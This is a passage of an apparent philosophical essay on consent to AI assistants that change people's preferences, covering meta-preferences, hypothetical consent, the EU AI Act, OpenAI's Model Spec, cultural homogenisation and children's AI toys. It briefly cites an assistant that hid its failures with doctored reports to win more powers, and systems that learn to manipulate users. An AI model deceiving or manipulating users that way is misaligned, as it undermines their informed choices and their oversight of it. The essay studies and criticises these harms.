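*Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) describes a co-author who feels shut out of a whole cuisine by disliking mushrooms and wishes to like them. This wish is a meta-preference, a preference about which preferences to have. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) adds that people also have preferences about how their preferences change. Someone who would like to enjoy mushrooms might welcome a good cook changing their taste but object to a hypnotist doing it.

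Such preferences can separate welcome from unwelcome influence when the same system causes both. The standard of natural preference shifts from Section 2 cannot do this, because it counts all of the system's effects against the system. Before the coaching, Ines wanted promotion and wished that she didn't, which Ashton and Franklin would call a "guilty pleasure". She also liked her choir and was glad to like it. The assistant respected her meta-preferences in weakening her ambition but went against them in weakening her attachment to the choir.

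The switch in the settings menu did not let Ines specify any of this. Suppose it had opened a page where she wrote that the assistant could remind her and argue with her but not flatter her, that no advertiser could have a part in the coaching, and that she wanted to keep the choir. Her consent would then have covered particular means and a particular agent, and the company could not have claimed later that it didn't know she wanted to keep the choir.

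Standing preferences also help decide which of a person's judgements others should respect. Many philosophers hold that respecting what a person would want if she were calm, informed and free from pressure serves her interests. Franklin and colleagues point out that these conditions are themselves meta-preferences, and that some people feel their true preferences emerge in the more emotional parts of their lives. An official who counted only Ines's calm judgements would be imposing a view about which Ines is the real one. By stating a standing preference, Ines can say for herself when she wants others to take her at her word.

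However, Franklin and colleagues note that a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strong ordinary preference, so a faint wish to be less ambitious would not justify a campaign against an ambition that Ines cherished.

A more serious weakness is that a system could change the meta-preferences first and then change everything else with the user's approval. Ashton and Franklin acknowledge this and leave open how easy it would be. They expect some protection because meta-preferences are more stable than other preferences. A new burger bar may change what someone wants for lunch without changing her wish to be healthy, though a chronic illness may change both. Nobody knows whether a year with an assistant is more like the burger bar or the illness. Ruth's case showed that influence can reach higher-order preferences, so what Ines writes in January, before any coaching, deserves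 more weight than what she writes in December.

### Consent that expires

Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender system able to predict its own effects could ask a user's permission before showing her anything that would change her preferences. They compare this to film ratings, which let people avoid films that might upset them. But a film rating describes content, whereas the recommender would have to describe how the content will affect the user. A company would need good forecasts of its influence to ask honestly, and those forecasts would also help it steer people.

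Asking for consent before every message would also exhaust users. A more practical version would let consent lapse every three months unless the user renewed it. In April, Ines's company could tell her that she had missed three practices since the beginning of March. Her renewed consent would then cover a side effect that the company could not have described to her in January. If she did nothing, the coaching would stop, so the company would no longer benefit from her inertia.

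Renewal alone runs into the problem of Gandhi's pills, since a slightly different Ines answers each time. It works better combined with a standing statement. The company could show her what she wrote in January about the choir, next to the record of missed practices, and ask whether she still wanted to keep it. Even if she said no, she would be judging the whole change against its starting point, which she never did in the original story. Renewal limits only future influence, since withdrawing consent does not by itself bring back an old love of singing.

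### What a person would have agreed to

When an unconscious patient needs a blood transfusion, doctors can't ask for her consent, so they reason that she would agree if she were awake. Enoch defends this reasoning, within limits, against two objections.

One objection is that hypothetical consent is not consent, just as water that would have been available under other conditions does not help a thirsty person. Enoch answers that whether a hypothetical substitute works depends on why we wanted the real thing. We want water to quench thirst, which hypothetical water cannot do. But if we want consent so that a person's life fits her deep commitments, knowing what she would have agreed to can serve that purpose.

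The other objection is that hypothetical consent adds nothing, because the patient would have agreed for some reason, such as wanting to live, and that reason already justifies the transfusion. Enoch replies that she might have agreed out of fear of death, blind obedience to doctors or a wish to finish a philosophy paper, and the doctors do not need to know which. In each case she would have agreed, and he argues that this is what makes the transfusion permissible.

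Enoch then varies the case. One patient is a Christian Scientist who refuses transfusions on religious grounds. Another refuses only because he is terrified of needles, and he wishes he weren't.

| Patient | Attitude to the transfusion | Does it violate a deep commitment? | Enoch's judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconscious, no objection | Would agree | No | Permissible |
| Unconscious, afraid of needles | Would refuse | No | Permissible |
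| Unconscious Christian Scientist | Would refuse | Yes | Troubling, perhaps wrong |
| Conscious, afraid of needles | Refuses | No | Troubling, perhaps permissible |
| Conscious Christian Scientist | Refuses | Yes | Most troubling |

The two unconscious patients who would refuse differ only in how deeply the refusal reflects their commitments. Enoch concludes that hypothetical consent can secure non-alienation when it reflects commitments the person identifies with, but that it cannot secure sovereignty, which depends on what the person actually decides. The parent at the dinner table has decided to have the salt, so what they would have decided under other conditions doesn't matter for sovereignty.

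Suppose Ines's company argues that she would have accepted the loss of the choir if it had asked her in January. It might be right, since it has records of many similar users. But the emergency room case is easy largely because the patient cannot decide anything, so the doctors override no decision. Ines could decide for herself, and she talked to the assistant every day that year. The company could have asked her and didn't, so it cannot appeal to what she would have said.

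Hypothetical refusal is more useful. If the company has good reason to think that Ines, as she was in January, would have objected, it should stop and ask her. A prediction of her answer can then restrain the company but never give it permission, and Ines makes the final decision.

### From standing preferences to constraints on a system

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) try to build ideas like these into the design of an AI system. They treat a person's preferences as a state that changes over time and has four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, long-term commitments that form part of her identity, and abstract values. The system tries to improve her wellbeing, which it can only estimate, within constraints on how it may change her.

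One constraint is that the layers should not pull against each other too much. Let D_coh be the disagreement between the layers at a given moment, when the person is in state θₜ and in situation sₜ. The total over a period from time 0 to time T is

J_coh = Σ γᵗ × D_coh(θₜ, sₜ), added up from t = 0 to t = T.

Here γ is above 0 and at most 1, and values below 1 make distant conflict count for less. The total must stay within a tolerance, ε_coh.

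In an example with invented figures, disagreement is measured from 0 to 1 and γ is 1. In January Ines wants promotion and wishes she didn't, so her D_coh starts at 0.60. If the coaching lowers it by 0.05 a month, the total over twelve months is 3.90. If nothing changes, the total is 7.20. With a tolerance of 5, the system may coach her but may not leave her as she is. Kanwal and Tran describe the tolerance as the amount of conflict that a system may induce, but the formula also counts the conflict Ines already had. Counting only the conflict that the system adds would fit their description better.

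The choir does not show up in these figures, because her layers never disagree as long as her wish to sing, her plans to attend and her sense of herself as a singer fade together. Conflict can also be healthy, since somebody who is beginning to doubt a bad habit or relationship is in conflict with herself. A system that minimised conflict would have a reason to settle such doubts quickly, in whichever direction was easier.

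### Judging from the end

The other main formula concerns regret. Kanwal and Tran observe that a system that serves momentary preferences may do things the person later wishes it hadn't. So they look back over the whole course of events, written τ, from the person's final state:

J_refl = D_refl(τ; θ_T).

D_refl is high if the person, judging by her final preferences, θ_T, would rather things had gone another way that was readily available, and low if she endorses what happened. It too must stay within a tolerance, ε_refl.

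The final standpoint is a product of the events it is used to judge. The cases of Bob and Derek from Section 3 show how much this matters. Suppose each case lasts ten steps and a life without poetry counts as 0 for Derek. Suppose also that dissatisfaction is the number of points by which the best alternative beats what happened, or 0 if no alternative is better.

| What the system does | Final self's score for what happened | Final self's score for the best alternative | Dissatisfaction |
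|---|---|---|---|
| Pushes Derek into poetry | -100 | 0 | 100 |
| Converts Bob to conspiracy theories | +1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Leaves Bob alone | 0 | -100 or worse | 0 |

The constraint protects Derek from a life he hates, which several of the standards in Section 3 would have driven him into. It rules out neither outcome for Bob, even at zero tolerance, because the converted Bob endorses his conversion and the original Bob endorses his peace and quiet. The system then chooses by its estimate of his wellbeing. If that estimate adds up his satisfaction over time, the system chooses conversion, which scores 800 points against 0. Kanwal and Tran want the estimate to include objective flourishing, which might count against conversion, but then Bob's protection comes from a theory of flourishing rather than from his endorsement.

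The formula can also penalise good changes. A person who comes to care about animals may wish she had given up meat years ago, so her final self judges the past more harshly than her old self would have. An assistant that never raised the subject would leave her with no such regret.

Requiring endorsement at the end therefore protects people only from influence that leaves them able to object. Kanwal and Tran recognise that the result depends on when people are asked, and mention judging endorsement over a window of time instead. A window entirely after the change would have the same problem.

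Their other constraints are more promising because they do not rely on the person's verdict. One forbids the system from increasing her factual errors about things that shape her preferences, which would rule out the doctored reports that made Ruth fond of delegating. Another limits how far her preferences can differ, at each moment, from those she would have under a baseline, such as minimal intervention or, for a student, a human tutor. With a maximum gap of 5 per cent, this constraint stops Gandhi after five pills. He cannot move the limit as his values change, because his preferences are always compared with those he would have if he had taken no pills.

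The same constraint also limits the sum of the gaps over time. A lasting change adds to that sum at every step, so even a small change that the person asked for would eventually exceed any fixed limit. Kanwal and Tran concede that a baseline of no intervention is unsuitable for someone already heading towards addiction or violence.

Kanwal and Tran call these constraints meta-preferences, a term they take from Franklin and colleagues, but whoever designs the system sets the tolerances. This brings back the liberal's question of who applies the test. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that their constraints are one possible set and that the numbers reflect moral choices. The user could make those choices instead under the same mathematics. If Ines set the limit on her own drift in January, the constraint would express her consent.

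### Protection that does not depend on consent

Everything so far leaves the decision with the person. The European Union's AI Act goes further. Article 5(1)(a) prohibits companies from selling or using an AI system if all of these conditions hold:

- It uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
- Its aim or its effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
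- As a result, they take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
- This causes significant harm to somebody, or is reasonably likely to.

According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the ban on manipulative AI applies even when nobody intended to manipulate. This matters for systems that learn to manipulate during training without their makers' knowledge. Justine Radel-Cormann of the European Audiovisual Observatory notes that the ban has applied since 2 February 2025, and that the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) are not binding.

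The article makes no exception for people who have agreed to the manipulation. By contrast, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, banned AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their "freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent". It also banned AI-generated child sexual abuse material, and nobody's consent can lift that ban. Both bans apply from 2 December 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026) by the law firm Abreu Advogados.

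It is reasonable to treat manipulation differently from images, because a person who agrees to an image can judge the request, while manipulation works by impairing the judgement that any later consent would need.

Franklin, Moreira Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, criticised a draft of the article for covering distorted behaviour but not changed preferences. A system might change what people like now but affect what they do only much later, when nobody would connect the two. They proposed prohibiting the deliberate distortion of preferences as well. The final article still refers to behaviour, so the criticism holds.

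Adding the word "preferences" would not have helped Ines, though. Her assistant coached her openly, and a court is unlikely to regard leaving a choir as significant harm. Ruth has a better case if her assistant hid its failures, because that deception led her to give it powers she would otherwise have withheld, and the lost work may have cost her a lot of money. The ban is best suited to deception that causes measurable harm. A wider ban would need evidence of what people would have preferred without the system, and that evidence hardly exists.

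### What OpenAI tells its models

Developers also set limits of their own. In the October 2025 edition of its *Model Spec*, which describes how its models should behave, OpenAI promised not to let anyone use them for targeted or large-scale manipulation, or to undermine human autonomy. Users cannot switch off these "red lines". The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz compared this edition with the October 2026 one in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found them unchanged.

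The 2026 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec names human agency as one of five values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes this as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. If a user seems likely to regret sending an angry email, the model may say so and help them think again. This is a cautious use of hypothetical consent, because the model may ask the user about the decision it predicts they would eventually make, but must not act as if they had already made it. A model that privately settles what someone "really" wants would be, in OpenAI's words, "substituting its own judgment, risking paternalism or worse".

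OpenAI's treatment of standing preferences is less protective. Suppose a user has told the model not to let them order sweets on impulse. If they later ask for a lava cake, the model checks first, but if they cancel the instruction, the model must order the cake. Mowshowitz thinks people should be able to bind themselves more firmly than this, or at least make such instructions slow to cancel. OpenAI's rule ensures that a present request prevails, but it would let a changed Ines delete her January instruction about the choir in one sentence. A week's delay would leave her the final say and give her time to notice what she was giving up.

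Company rules are also less binding than law. In the same revision, OpenAI let users override its rule about controlling the side effects of a model's actions, which previously nobody outside the company could override. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, the company says its current models do not yet fully reflect the new document. The rules are easier to apply to an email than to a year of coaching. A model can raise a doubt before sending the email, but no single message ended Ines's time in the choir.

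### The charge of paternalism

A rule that protects people whatever they have agreed to looks like a clear case of paternalism, which means overriding a competent person's choice for her own good. Liberals will ask why adults may not accept a manipulative coach if they want one.

Most users never made the choice that the rule supposedly overrides. Ruth did not choose to read doctored reports, and banning them serves her wish to know how the assistant was doing. Such a rule supports sovereignty by protecting the ability to decide, as a law against forged signatures does.

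The charge has more force when somebody openly wants hidden influence. Suppose reminders have never worked for Ines, and in January she asks the company to influence her in ways she won't notice. Colburn would not call this covert, since she arranged it herself. The European ban would usually leave her free to do it, because it applies only where significant harm is likely. Where harm is likely, the ban does override her, and its defenders should admit that this is paternalism. They can reply that she could not monitor or stop an influence she could not see. They can add that if people could waive the ban, every company would put the waiver into the terms that users accept without reading, and the ban would protect nobody. I find the second argument stronger, but it means restricting a few clear-headed people to protect everybody else.

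Limits on open influence are harder to defend. Suppose a man asks an assistant to argue him out of a lifelong prejudice, and it succeeds with true facts and fair arguments. A regulator who capped the total change in anyone's values would have to stop the assistant halfway. Franklin and colleagues mention "libertarian paternalism", the view that officials may guide people towards their own goals as long as they don't coerce them or change those goals, but this man wants his goals to change. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI similarly cites people's autonomy and intellectual freedom as a reason for not training its models to pursue the good of humanity on their own initiative. So the liberal argument succeeds against an official cap on honest persuasion. The person should set any limit on how far an assistant may change them by open means, and companies should ask for that limit before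 the coaching begins.

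## Whether one person's consent can cover a change that others share

Ines could have limited how much her assistant changed her, but she could not have set that limit for anyone else. Suppose her choir has thirty members, and nine of the others also have assistants coaching them towards goals such as a marathon, a promotion or more time with their children. All ten agreed to the coaching, and all ten drift away from singing. By December the choir has twenty members and too few tenors, and it closes. Tomas, who has sung in it for twenty years, has never used an AI assistant. He loses his Tuesday evenings with the choir and most of the people he knew who cared about singing.

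Assume that the ten leavers understood the coaching, renewed their consent every three months and could have stopped at any time. There is still an argument that their consent does not cover what happened to the choir:

1. People learn much of what they value from one another, and keep it alive together.
2. So when enough people change their values, the norms and options that other people face change too.
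3. Those other people did not consent, and nobody can consent for them.
4. Each user agreed only to a change in herself, and nobody asked any of them about all the changes together.
5. So separate consents, even valid ones, do not add up to permission for the combined change.

Kanwal and Tran cite support for the claim that values are social. The sociologist Gabriel de Tarde argued that desires spread by imitation, and later research on networks found that the people someone meets shape what she comes to want. Kanwal and Tran also describe an experiment in which researchers placed automated agents in a network of people. The agents encouraged cooperation only between selected pairs, yet cooperation rose overall.

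People also need others in order to act on some of their values. Tomas can go on loving music alone, but he needs other singers for a choir. Norms also depend on what other people do. If most of Ines's colleagues stop accepting overtime, those who still accept it begin to look odd, and may start to wonder whether they are odd. But affecting other people is not wrong in itself, and the effects can be welcome. Ines's friends, for example, are presumably glad to see more of her.

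Nobody can consent for Tomas, for the same reason that Ines cannot waive a duty owed to her sister. It is harder to say whether the company owes him anything, and the strongest objection to the argument depends on the answer.

The claim about adding up consents is easier to defend. Each of the ten singers made a decision about their own evenings, and all ten might have voted to keep the choir open if asked. Gandhi's pills led one man by small steps to a result he would have refused, while here many people take one small step each. Researchers in social choice, the theory of how groups combine their members' judgements, treat the move from individual consent to society's consent as a separate problem, for instance in *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026).

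### A town of a thousand people

In a hypothetical town of 1,000 people, everyone values either friends, work, music or politics most in life, with 250 people in each group. We can measure the variety of values by the chance that two residents picked at random value different things most, which is 1 - 4 × 0.25² = 0.75.

Then an assistant arrives whose advice happens to favour friendship. People from all four groups adopt it at the same rate. Among adopters, 70 per cent end up putting friends first, and 10 per cent choose each of the other three. If x is the share of residents who adopt, the variety in the town becomes

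0.75 - 0.27x².

Adopting gives a person 5 points because her life runs more smoothly. Everyone, whether or not they adopt, also benefits from living among people with different values, because these differences keep choirs and political clubs going. Suppose this benefit is 40 points multiplied by the variety of values.

| Adopters | Variety | Score of someone who holds out | Score of an adopter |
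|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 30.0 | (none) |
| 400 | 0.71 | 28.3 | 33.3 |
| 800 | 0.58 | 23.1 | 28.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.48 | (none) | 24.2 |

An adopter always scores 5 points more than a neighbour who doesn't adopt, so each person does better by adopting, whatever the others do. But once about 680 people have adopted, even the adopters are worse off than everyone was at the start. The last person to adopt lowers each resident's score by only about 0.02 points, but this adds up to more than 21 points across the town, compared with her own gain of 5.

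The first hundred adopters lower the variety only from 0.75 to 0.747. A company could therefore tell each of them accurately what the product would do to her and the people around her without mentioning the eventual loss.

Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026) prove a result of this kind for writing style in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*. In their model, writers choose how closely to imitate the style of a shared AI system. Imitation makes their writing clearer, but they lose some of their own voice, and each writer also likes to stand out. A writer who conforms makes everyone else stand out less, but has no reason to take that into account. If the reward for conforming has a weight of 3, and keeping one's voice and standing out have a weight of 1 each, writers go two-thirds of the way towards the system's style. The group would do best at halfway, where variety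 would be 2.25 times as great. Writers who refuse to conform are also worse off, because there is less variety for them to stand out against.

In the same model, convergence does no harm if nobody cares about standing out. Conforming is then useful standardisation, like agreeing on how to spell. The loss in the town similarly depends on the 40 points, and someone who believes that friendship is the most important thing in life may think the town has improved. Accepting the argument therefore requires some reason to value variety, for example that people with unusual values are often the first to notice what everyone else has got wrong.

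### When one person's permission exposes another

Data protection specialists faced a similar problem earlier. When someone lets an app read her contacts, the app learns about people who never agreed to this. *Limits of Individual Consent and Models of Distributed Consent* (Lovato, Allard and colleagues, 2020) cites research finding that about 95 per cent of the achievable accuracy in predicting a person is available from her social ties, without any of her own data.

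Lovato and colleagues simulated how far such exposure spreads, using Facebook friendship networks recorded at American colleges in 2005. They assumed that two-thirds of users used the loosest privacy setting and that an outsider gained direct access to 1 per cent of those accounts. An outsider who could also work out facts about people up to two links away could observe 90 to 100 per cent of the network.

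One proposed remedy is "distributed consent", in which a person's permission depends on the choices of the people around her. A user shares her data only with contacts who have themselves shut out third parties. In simulations, the setting made little difference while few people used it. Once about one user in five had adopted it, the number of people a third party could observe began to fall sharply, and at one in three almost half of all accounts were safe. Some people who had not chosen the setting gained protection because their friends had. When users belonged to two platforms, however, the benefit was small unless at least nine in ten of those who chose the setting used it on both.

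The choir could have made such an agreement. Each singer might have let her assistant suggest other plans for Tuesdays only while fewer than five members were doing the same. Everyone would still have decided for herself, and the choir would probably have survived. But such an agreement works only among people who know that they depend on one another and can agree on a threshold in time.

The parallel has other limits. In the simulations, a user protects herself by cutting off careless contacts. Tomas can't protect himself by avoiding people whose values have changed, because losing their company is the harm. He also has some claim over data about him, whereas Ines's love of singing was never his. So the parallel supports the idea that one person's permission can affect people who never gave it, but not that Tomas was entitled to have Ines stay as she was.

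Kyi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *From Clicks to Consensus*, go further than Lovato and colleagues by proposing that assemblies should consent on behalf of everyone affected.

### Evidence from shared language

The best evidence on whether AI is changing what large groups of people share concerns words. In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) searched podcasts for words that ChatGPT uses especially often, and they have since extended the study to episodes from 2026. They excluded scripted speech, which a chatbot might have written, leaving 824,634 episodes of unscripted conversation. They compared each word with a combination of other words whose use had followed the same pattern before ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

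Between 13 and 18 months after ChatGPT's release, the share of science and technology podcast episodes containing "delve" was about 44 per cent higher than expected from the comparison, and the share of education and business episodes was about 30 per cent higher. The rise across podcasts in general was small and uncertain, and there was no rise in sports podcasts. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most strongly, 28 became more common.

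The researchers then ran an experiment with 496 people to test whether talking to a chatbot is enough to cause this. Participants played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that consistently used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, they described new pictures aloud without the chatbot. They used its word 58 per cent of the time and the alternative 23 per cent. Only 15 had noticed anything about its choice of words.

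The participants had at least agreed to talk to a chatbot. People who only listen to podcasts have not agreed to this, though they may hear words typical of the chatbot more often. Yakura and colleagues did not measure whether listeners take up those words. In their simulation, however, one highly connected source that always used the same word could spread it to people who never had contact with the source.

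By 2026, however, "delve" had fallen below its expected level in most of the podcast categories. People had learned that it was a sign of AI writing, and OpenAI's newer models had stopped favouring it. A shared change can therefore reverse within two years if people notice and dislike it. Most changes in values have no such obvious marker. A change in vocabulary also need not reflect a change in values, since a presenter can say "meticulous" more often without caring more about precision.

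### Better work from each person, less variety from everyone

Creative work is a little closer to values, because people use it to express what they find interesting or moving. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) gave some writers story ideas from a language model. Readers judged the resulting stories more creative, better written and more enjoyable, and the less creative writers gained most. But the stories were also more alike. Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, in which each person gains from a choice that leaves the group worse off.

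Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, studied how the effect grows as more people use the same system. In one task, participants explained why the stars might be vanishing from the night sky one by one. Three people suggested an artist rubbing out an illusion, a cloud drifting across the galaxy, and aliens draining the stars' energy, while three answers from the AI all involved dark matter. Across hypotheses and short stories, AI help generally raised the average quality of the work but reduced its variety, most of all where users simply copied the AI's answer.

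The effect on variety depends heavily on how people use the system. When the AI offered ideas and people wrote the final text, hypotheses were more varied than when people worked alone, and stories were only slightly less varied. Nguyen and colleagues estimated the effect of adoption by mixing work from people with and without AI help, rather than observing a real community adopt the technology.

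Other studies mostly agree. *AI and jobs* (2025) reports that 52,000 chess players improved with AI feedback but converged on similar opening moves. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) cites three studies in which essays by people added two to eight times as much variety to a collection as essays by GPT-4 did. *One Tool, One Taste?* (2026) describes a more mixed result from a public contest. People working alone proposed more novel solutions than people working with AI, but the AI-assisted solutions were more feasible and more valuable.

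So the town of a thousand people is a reasonable picture of what happens to stories and chess openings. No one has tested whether it also describes what people care about. People with very different ideas about family could write a thousand similar stories about grief.

### A simulated society

In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, published in September 2026, Atif, Saha and Choudhury studied the values of simulated people. They created 1,238 personas from real respondents' answers to the World Values Survey, an international questionnaire. Language models played these personas in 3,895 conversations on subjects such as farmers' water use and the retirement age. The researchers placed each persona on two scales, one from traditional to secular values and the other from "survival" values, which stress security, to "self-expression" values.

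The table shows the share of personas whose values drifted between their first two conversations and their whole history, and how two groups changed in size. At the start, 10.3 per cent of the assigned profiles were traditional and survival-minded, and 19.8 per cent were balanced on both scales.

| Model playing the personas | Personas that drifted | Traditional and survival-minded at the end | Balanced on both scales at the end |
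|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.9% | 18.4% | 13.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.9% | 37.2% | 7.7% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 6.4% | 39.2% | 6.6% |

These figures don't show that tiny individual changes can transform a society, because the two measurements have different starting points. Atif and colleagues measured drift from a persona's first conversations, but measured the change in the population from the profiles they had assigned. More than half of the personas failed to express their assigned values from the outset, so most of the distortion was present almost immediately and the conversations did not cause it.

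The result is still a warning to anyone who uses simulated people to predict how a real society would respond to a policy or product. It is not evidence that real people's values are drifting, or that they would drift in this direction. But the simulation does illustrate that checks on each individual can look reassuring even when the population as a whole looks wrong. A company that monitored only its users' individual drift could therefore miss a change in the mix of values around them.

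### Earlier changes that nobody agreed to

Print, trade, migration and fashion all changed what people valued, and nobody asked whole societies for permission. Printers spread religious pamphlets to towns whose bishops wanted to keep them out. If Tomas has a valid complaint about assistants, those bishops seem to have had a similar one about the printing press. The argument from shared values would then condemn most cultural change in history, including changes that almost everyone now welcomes. For example, women entered the professions against the settled values of many people who never agreed to it.

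Philosophers have discussed the underlying question mainly in debates about migration. Scheffler (2009), in *Immigration and the significance of culture*, argues that migration inevitably changes both newcomers and hosts, and that neither has a general right to preserve a culture from such change. The economist Bryan Caplan, in a passage quoted in Cafe Hayek's *quotation of the day 5276* (2026), argues more bluntly that nobody has a right to their culture, because culture is other people, including whom those people want to date and marry. An earlier version of his essay, FEE's *You Have No Right to Your Culture* (2019), adds that people have no right to make others follow in their footsteps.

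This seems right about Ines. Tomas may miss her, but she did not wrong him by leaving, and he had no right to veto how she spent her evenings. Even philosophers who take culture seriously as a public interest rarely give individuals such a veto. In *Immigration*, Miller (2005) argues that culture can justify a state in limiting immigration, but that decision is the state's to make.

A second defence appeals to free exchange in general. Robert Nozick imagined a million basketball fans who each pay 25 cents to watch Wilt Chamberlain play. Chamberlain ends up much richer than anyone else, but since every fan paid willingly, it is hard to see what anyone could complain about. Philosophy, et cetera (2005) sets out a reply by G. A. Cohen. The fans may care about living in an equal society and still buy tickets, because one person's boycott would achieve nothing. They might therefore prefer a tax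 that keeps inequality within limits, so that they can watch with a clear conscience.

Cohen's reply fits the ten singers, who might all have preferred an arrangement that kept the choir going. It does not apply if they cared more about their marathons and promotions than about the choir. In that case, only people like Tomas might have a complaint.

So the argument from shared values fails if it means that people wrong their neighbours by changing. A narrower version about the company survives. Caplan denies Tomas a right on the grounds that other people are free to live as they like. That freedom belongs to Ines, and the company cannot use it to justify its own influence over thousands of people at once. In competition law, regulators can similarly block a merger even when both firms' owners agree to it, because their agreement does not settle how the merger will affect customers.

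The narrower version needs a reason for treating an AI company differently from a printer or a fashion house, which also influence many people at once.

### What might make AI different

One possible difference is that AI has few suppliers. Yakura and colleagues point out that many users talk to a handful of AI systems, an arrangement closer to early broadcasting than to the exchange between equals on the internet. The situation is therefore not new, although many countries regulated broadcasters partly for this reason. The number of suppliers could also change.

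It is less clear that more suppliers would restore variety. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports that people's writing converges even when they use models from different companies. Nguyen and colleagues, by contrast, preserved more variety in most settings by using five models, but they also gave the models many different personas, which may explain part of the improvement. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) also proposes varying the personas.

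Personalisation might help too. In simulations by Thejaswi and colleagues, writing styles were about three times as varied when each author's model learned only from that author as when every model learned from the whole population. With values, though, an assistant that learned only from Bob after he became a conspiracy theorist would preserve the town's variety by keeping him a conspiracy theorist.

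Speed is another difference. ChatGPT had more than 100 million users within two months, while printed books took centuries to reach most people. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, note that developers can change an AI system in days, while norms, skills and laws take weeks, months or years to adjust. Slow change gives people time to notice what they are losing, and much of it has happened as one generation replaced another. The history of "delve" suggests that people can sometimes react quickly too. Companies and governments could also slow the change, for example by spacing out major updates to assistants that coach people.

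A third reply is that nobody can opt out in practice. Tomas never used an assistant, and the holdouts in the invented town lost more than the adopters did. Opting out will remain impossible as long as values are shared, whatever companies do. But this was also true of print and migration, since someone who refused to read pamphlets still had to live among people who had read them. The inability to opt out therefore raises the stakes, but it doesn't distinguish AI from earlier influences.

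The best reply is that an AI assistant can be optimised towards a target. Advertisers, missionaries and fashion houses also tried to change what people wanted, but they sent much the same message to everyone and learned slowly whether it had worked. An assistant can adjust to each user every day, and its maker can measure the results and keep whatever works. A firm with the performative power described in Section 2 can therefore push a whole population in one direction without anyone outside the firm knowing which.

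This reply also depends on facts that could change, since companies could stop training systems on measures that reward such influence. Some collective harms could remain, because systems that serve each user faithfully can still leave users worse off as a group. Trivedi and colleagues imagine restaurant-booking assistants that reserve extra tables to make sure their users get one. Restaurants respond by overbooking, and the result is empty tables and hundreds of people without dinner. Even so, a company with no target would have a better claim to be like the printer, who made a change possible but did not steer it.

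*Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that earlier technologies, from the printing press to recommender systems, amplified and shaped what people contributed to culture, while AI could replace their contribution. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes an extreme case in which culture changes too fast for people to understand and no longer serves them. If these forecasts came true, Caplan's defence of cultural change would lose its basis, because culture would no longer consist of other people living as they choose.

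For now, Ines's friends are still people, and most of the effects on Tomas come through them. His complaint against the company is strongest if it knew what was happening to groups like his choir. It could count how many users in each town had given up a club or a regular commitment since the coaching began. None of the ten singers could have learned this from her own settings, and the company could have told them before the choir ran short of tenors.

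## Children and others whose values are still forming

The ten singers who left the choir had values before their coaching began, so we can at least ask whether they would have agreed to the loss. That question makes much less sense for Ines's niece, Mina. When Mina is five, her mother, who works long hours, buys her a stuffed rabbit that can hold a conversation. It remembers what Mina tells it, praises her drawings and always wants to play. At nine she gets an AI assistant on a tablet. At eighteen she is polite and confident, consults the assistant before every important decision, and is glad that she grew up this way.

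Mina is invented, but toys like the rabbit exist. *What we still don't know about AI and children's relationships* (Shah and Murphy-Reuter, 2026) describes two children, aged five and six, who named their toy Gremmy and tucked it into a doll's bed. Days later, the six-year-old mentioned something Gremmy had taught her. When its battery ran low, the toy told the five-year-old to find a charger, without suggesting that he ask an adult, and he searched the house for one.

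### No earlier self to ask

Callard, following the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, distinguishes valuing something from merely wanting it. Someone who values opera believes it is good, responds to it emotionally, sees it as a reason to act, and thinks these responses are warranted. Five-year-old Mina loves her rabbit but has hardly begun to ask whether anything deserves her love.

The safeguards proposed for Ines relied on what she cared about in January, but Mina has no such starting point. Comparing her with the person she would have become without the rabbit doesn't help much, because television, a nanny or an older cousin would have shaped her instead, and none of them would have produced the real Mina.

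The influence may also shape the abilities Mina will later need to consent. Shah and Murphy-Reuter note that children learn empathy and resilience partly through friction with other people, who misunderstand them, get upset and have needs of their own. A toy has no feelings to hurt, so a child doesn't have to make amends with it. Nobody yet knows how much this matters. If it matters a great deal, Mina could reach eighteen less able to consent to anything, including more years with the assistant.

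The difference between Mina and Ines shrinks as Mina grows up. A ten-year-old has views about fairness, and a fifteen-year-old may hold firmer religious convictions than her parents do.

### What parents can permit

When a person cannot consent, someone else may decide for her, which is called proxy consent. A proxy for an adult who has lost capacity tries to choose as that adult would have chosen. Gunderson (2008), in *Genetic Engineering and the Consent of Future Persons*, points out that nobody can do this for someone who has never been competent. The proxy can only judge what would be best for her. So when Mina's mother accepts the rabbit's terms of service, she is using her own authority as a parent, which she holds for Mina's benefit, rather than passing on Mina's permission.

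This works fairly well for vaccines, because people largely agree about what health is. It works less well for values, since Mina's mother and Ines would disagree about whether a child should grow up ambitious.

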